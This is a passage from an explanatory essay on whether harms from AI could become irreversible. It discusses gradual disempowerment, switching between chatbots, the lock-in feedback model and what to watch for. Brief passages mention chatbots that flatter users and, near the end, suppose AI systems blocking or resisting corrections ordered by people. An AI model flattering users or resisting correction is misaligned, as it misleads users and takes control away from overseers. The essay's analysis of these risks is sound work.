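*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) gives another reason why corrections might stop working. People influence institutions deliberately when they vote, strike or boycott a company. But institutions also look after people because they need them as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and customers. If AI systems do the work, this need disappears. Deliberate influence weakens too, because a strike puts no pressure on an employer that can manage without the strikers.

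Suppose a government raises 100 in tax, 90 from people's work and 10 from AI companies. If neglected schools reduce people's earnings by a tenth, the government loses 9. If the shares were reversed, it would lose only 1.

Kulveit and colleagues compare this loss of influence to what happens in rentier states, which live on income such as oil revenue and tend to depend less on their citizens. The comparison supports the mechanism but doesn't show that the loss is inevitable. Norway has large oil revenues and is still a democracy, perhaps because its democratic institutions were already strong when it found the oil.

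Much of what has limited the harm from metrics so far depends on companies needing people. Google had a reason to remove bad adverts because users were learning to ignore all adverts, and Facebook's advertisers pay to reach people with money to spend. If AI agents did most of the buying, a service could harm people without losing much income.

The economic part of this argument is still a prediction. Kulveit and colleagues report that labour has received around 60 per cent of American GDP for over a century and that consumer spending makes up around 70 per cent of it. They expect both shares to fall if AI replaces most workers, unless governments redistribute income on an unprecedented scale.

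If people lived on income redistributed through taxes on AI, they could still buy what they needed, but they would depend on a state that depended less on them. Kulveit and colleagues argue that using one institution to correct another often moves the problem from one to the other in this way.

### How the five obstacles change

Companies probably become more reluctant to give up a measured gain when a single model does many jobs, because they lose more by going back to an earlier version. An AI company can store an old version and restore it within about a day, as OpenAI did in April 2025, much more easily than a publisher can rehire its reporters. But restoring it gives up every improvement made since then, which is why OpenAI kept one flattering version.

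Revenue can still be an obstacle to fixing harms, but in a different form. Suppose an insurer pays for an AI agent that handles claims. The agent does not need to hold anyone's attention, so the old conflict over time spent disappears. But the insurer judges the agent by what it can count, such as claims closed per day, and that figure may not reveal that the agent wrongly refused a customer. If the AI company trains the agent to be slower and fairer, the insurer may buy a rival's agent instead.

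Users adapt to a chatbot partly by telling it about themselves. A chatbot's memory, the facts and preferences it keeps from past conversations, makes it more useful over time and harder to leave. Sanglaji (2026) acknowledges in Google's announcement *Make the switch* that starting again with an assistant that doesn't know you "can feel daunting". Android Authority reports that people tend to stick with one chatbot to keep their chat history and the chatbot's memory of them.

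But competitors have a strong reason to make switching easier. In March 2026, Google introduced tools for importing memories and past chats into its chatbot, Gemini. Anthropic's *Switch to Claude without starting over* advertises that people can import what matters into its chatbot, Claude, in under a minute, and Anthropic's *Import and export your memory from Claude* explains how to take their memory elsewhere. According to Engadget's *Here's how to switch from ChatGPT to Claude without losing any information*, there isn't much to learn, and the main challenge is moving the saved context.

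In Burnat and Davidson's model, customers have more recourse against a supplier when it is easier to switch, so making it easy for users to import their data into a rival chatbot could put pressure on a company whose chatbot flatters them.

With Anthropic's import method, the user asks the old chatbot to write down what it has stored about them and pastes the answer into Claude, so the method works only if that answer is complete. A list of facts also doesn't reproduce the manner that many of GPT-4o's users missed. And if the old chatbot has recorded that someone likes encouragement, the new one may flatter them from the first conversation.

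Network effects matter little for chatbots, but Kulveit and colleagues expect them to return in another form. If much of public discussion and everyday business goes through AI, people will need it to take part fully, much as they now need lawyers to deal with the legal system. This would tie them to AI in general rather than to one company's model.

Ecosystem adaptation probably grows most, because employers may reorganise their work around AI agents. Suppose a law firm gives its junior research to an agent and stops hiring trainees. After a year, it can still hire people trained at other firms. If every firm does the same for ten years, few lawyers will have ten years' experience or less, and training the missing lawyers will take another decade. Clarke imagines medical and law schools closing for this reason. Kulveit and colleagues add that people may stop training for a job before AI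 can do it, because they expect it soon will.

The law firm could still replace one company's agent with another's, perhaps in a week. Switching protects the firm against a fault in a single model, but not against one that all the models share because every company trains on the same kind of user approval.

### Feedback between models and beliefs

Training on user approval creates a loop, because the model's answers influence users and the company trains the next version on what those users write and approve. As in performative prediction, the model changes the data it later learns from. Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) suggest in *The Lock-in Hypothesis* that this loop could entrench false beliefs. They use "lock-in" for a state in which some beliefs become dominant and persistent while the alternatives fade or disappear.

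In their formal model, one AI system and *N* − 1 people estimate the same unknown number. In each round, everyone takes a measurement with random error. People tell the AI their current estimate and how certain they are, and the AI sends back its combined estimate. The AI gives each person's stated certainty a weight of λ₁, and each person gives the AI's a weight of λ₂. A weight of 1 means accepting the other's certainty in full, and 0 means ignoring it.

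People treat the AI's answer as independent evidence, although it already includes their own earlier opinions. They therefore count those opinions twice, and the AI then learns from their inflated certainty. Qiu and colleagues prove that the outcome depends on the quantity

(*N* − 1)λ₁λ₂

If this is 1 or less, everyone's estimate approaches the truth. If it is more than 1, nobody's does.

The quantity measures how much certainty comes back when one unit goes round the loop once. With 100 people and both weights at 0.08, 0.64 units come back after one trip and only 0.11 after five. With both weights at 0.12, 1.44 units come back after one trip and 6.2 after five. New measurements add certainty at a steady rate, so in the second case they can't keep up with the exponential growth, and the group becomes ever more certain of an estimate distorted by its early errors.

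With 100 people, weights just above 0.1 are enough to cause this, but only because the AI adds up everyone's certainty. If it averaged instead, λ₁ would be 1/100 and the quantity would equal λ₂, so the group would go wrong only if people trusted the AI more than themselves. Qiu and colleagues accept that people tend to trust each opinion less as a group grows, so a large *N* doesn't guarantee lock-in. They also mention forces the model omits, such as fact-checking and AI abilities that don't come from human opinions.

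They then simulated the loop with 100 artificial people, each played by the language model GPT-4.1-Nano. The same model played an authority that read everyone's beliefs and sent back a summary. The four topics came from a Reddit debating forum and included whether population decline is good for future generations. On a scale from 0 to 1, the group's beliefs ended near 0.1 or 0.9 on every topic.

This shows that the loop can produce convergence, but the set-up made convergence likely. Qiu and colleagues told the simulated people to consult the authority and update their beliefs, and gave them no new evidence. The researchers used one model for every role, so its tendencies may also explain some of the result.

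Qiu and colleagues' evidence from real use comes from WildChat, a set of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had with ChatGPT models through a third-party website over about a year. They extracted the concepts in people's messages, arranged them in a tree from general to specific, and measured diversity by how far apart two randomly chosen concepts tended to be. They focused on concepts about morality, politics or religion.

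Over the year, the diversity of these concepts fell among people using GPT-4 but rose among people using GPT-3.5-turbo. The trend turned downwards each of the three times the site switched to a newer version of one of these models. This fits the hypothesis better than a steady decline would, because most other influences on what people write change gradually. When Qiu and colleagues followed the most active 1 per cent of users and allowed for other differences, all six of their measures pointed towards less diversity after updates, but only two were statistically significant.

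Qiu and colleagues call their evidence early and say they aren't certain why diversity fell. A new version of a chatbot may be better at particular tasks, which would change what people ask without changing what they believe. The average person in the data had only about five conversations, which gives a chatbot little chance to change their mind. People can also write about a narrower range of moral questions without holding false beliefs about them.

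If the hypothesis is right, the loop threatens correction mainly by changing what people regard as harmful, not by making harms more costly to fix. People correct a harm only while enough of them still regard it as one. For example, a population that had learned its standards partly from flattering chatbots might no longer see flattery as a fault.

### Costly reversal and impossible reversal

Sceptics object that these arguments mostly show that reversal would be difficult. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, call a loss of human influence permanent only if there is no realistic way to restore it. They argue that handing decisions to AI doesn't show that the loss is permanent, because people may still be able to overrule the system, replace it or revise the whole arrangement.

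In the example of the company that regrets its metric, the reversal cost is 30 and the company stops once the harm it bears exceeds 16 a year. If the reversal cost grew by 20 per cent a year for ten years, it would reach about 186. The company would then tolerate much more harm, but it would still stop once the harm exceeded about 47 a year. Reversal would be impossible only if the people in charge could no longer carry it out, however much they were willing to spend.

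Dependence on AI makes a bad metric permanent only if nobody can retrain or replace the systems that use it. Clarke compares AI to electricity, which society could hardly give up even if research showed that it was harmful in the long run. But a country that can't give up electricity can still replace a coal-fired power station, and a hospital that can't manage without AI diagnosis may be able to have its system retrained for a better goal.

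However, if reversing a harm requires sacrifices that nobody ever makes, the effect is much the same as if the harm were irreversible. Clarke points out that farming may have made human life worse on average for thousands of years, although scholars disagree about some of the evidence. Once farming had increased a community's numbers, it could no longer feed everyone by hunting and gathering. A return was physically possible, but for people living at the time the change might as well have been permanent.

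In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that accounts such as *Gradual Disempowerment* treat people as onlookers. He argues that the feedback loops in *Gradual Disempowerment* all make matters worse, whereas people who lose work or status usually organise. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and unions in the creative industries have used strikes and bargaining to demand rules on AI. He also expects Europe, China and the United States to adopt AI at different speeds and under different rules, so he considers a uniform worldwide loss of control unlikely.

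These differences could greatly affect whether the harms can be reversed. If one large country kept training doctors and lawyers, others could learn from it later. But Kulveit and colleagues do consider resistance. They argue that companies would use their growing wealth to influence policy and public opinion, and that AI surveillance could help states suppress protest. Jedlička himself notes that the machine-breakers' direct effect was often short-lived, and he thinks that conflict over AI could itself be very disruptive.

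### What to watch for

One useful measure is how long AI companies take to withdraw a faulty model from business customers. Christiano's side gains support if withdrawals get slower as customers build agents into their work, and the sceptics gain support if customers can replace an agent overnight and carry on. It would also help to know whether employers who regret using agents can rehire staff within months, and whether fewer people train for occupations that AI can't yet perform.

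Easy memory imports between chatbots make it possible to test whether competition reduces such harms. If it does, users should move away from chatbots that harm them, and companies should become less willing to release flattering models. If people can switch freely and every major chatbot stays equally sycophantic, the difficulty of switching was not the main obstacle to reducing the harm.

An AI company could test the lock-in hypothesis by training two versions of a model, one with recent user feedback and one without, and assigning them to users at random. The hypothesis would gain support if users of the version trained on feedback came to hold a narrower range of beliefs than the other group and became less willing to change them when shown good evidence. If the groups didn't differ, the falls in the WildChat data probably had another cause.

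Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking AI's share of GDP and the share of major corporate decisions that AI systems make. Rising shares would show growing reliance on AI, but the sceptics could still be right if governments kept responding to voters and companies kept correcting faults. It would be more worrying if auditors could no longer tell, without another AI system's help, whether a correction had worked.

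The strongest evidence that more capable AI makes these harms permanent would be a case where AI systems running part of an institution blocked a correction that the people in charge had ordered. A single model resisting changes in a laboratory would be weaker evidence, because its developers could still switch it off and restore an earlier version.
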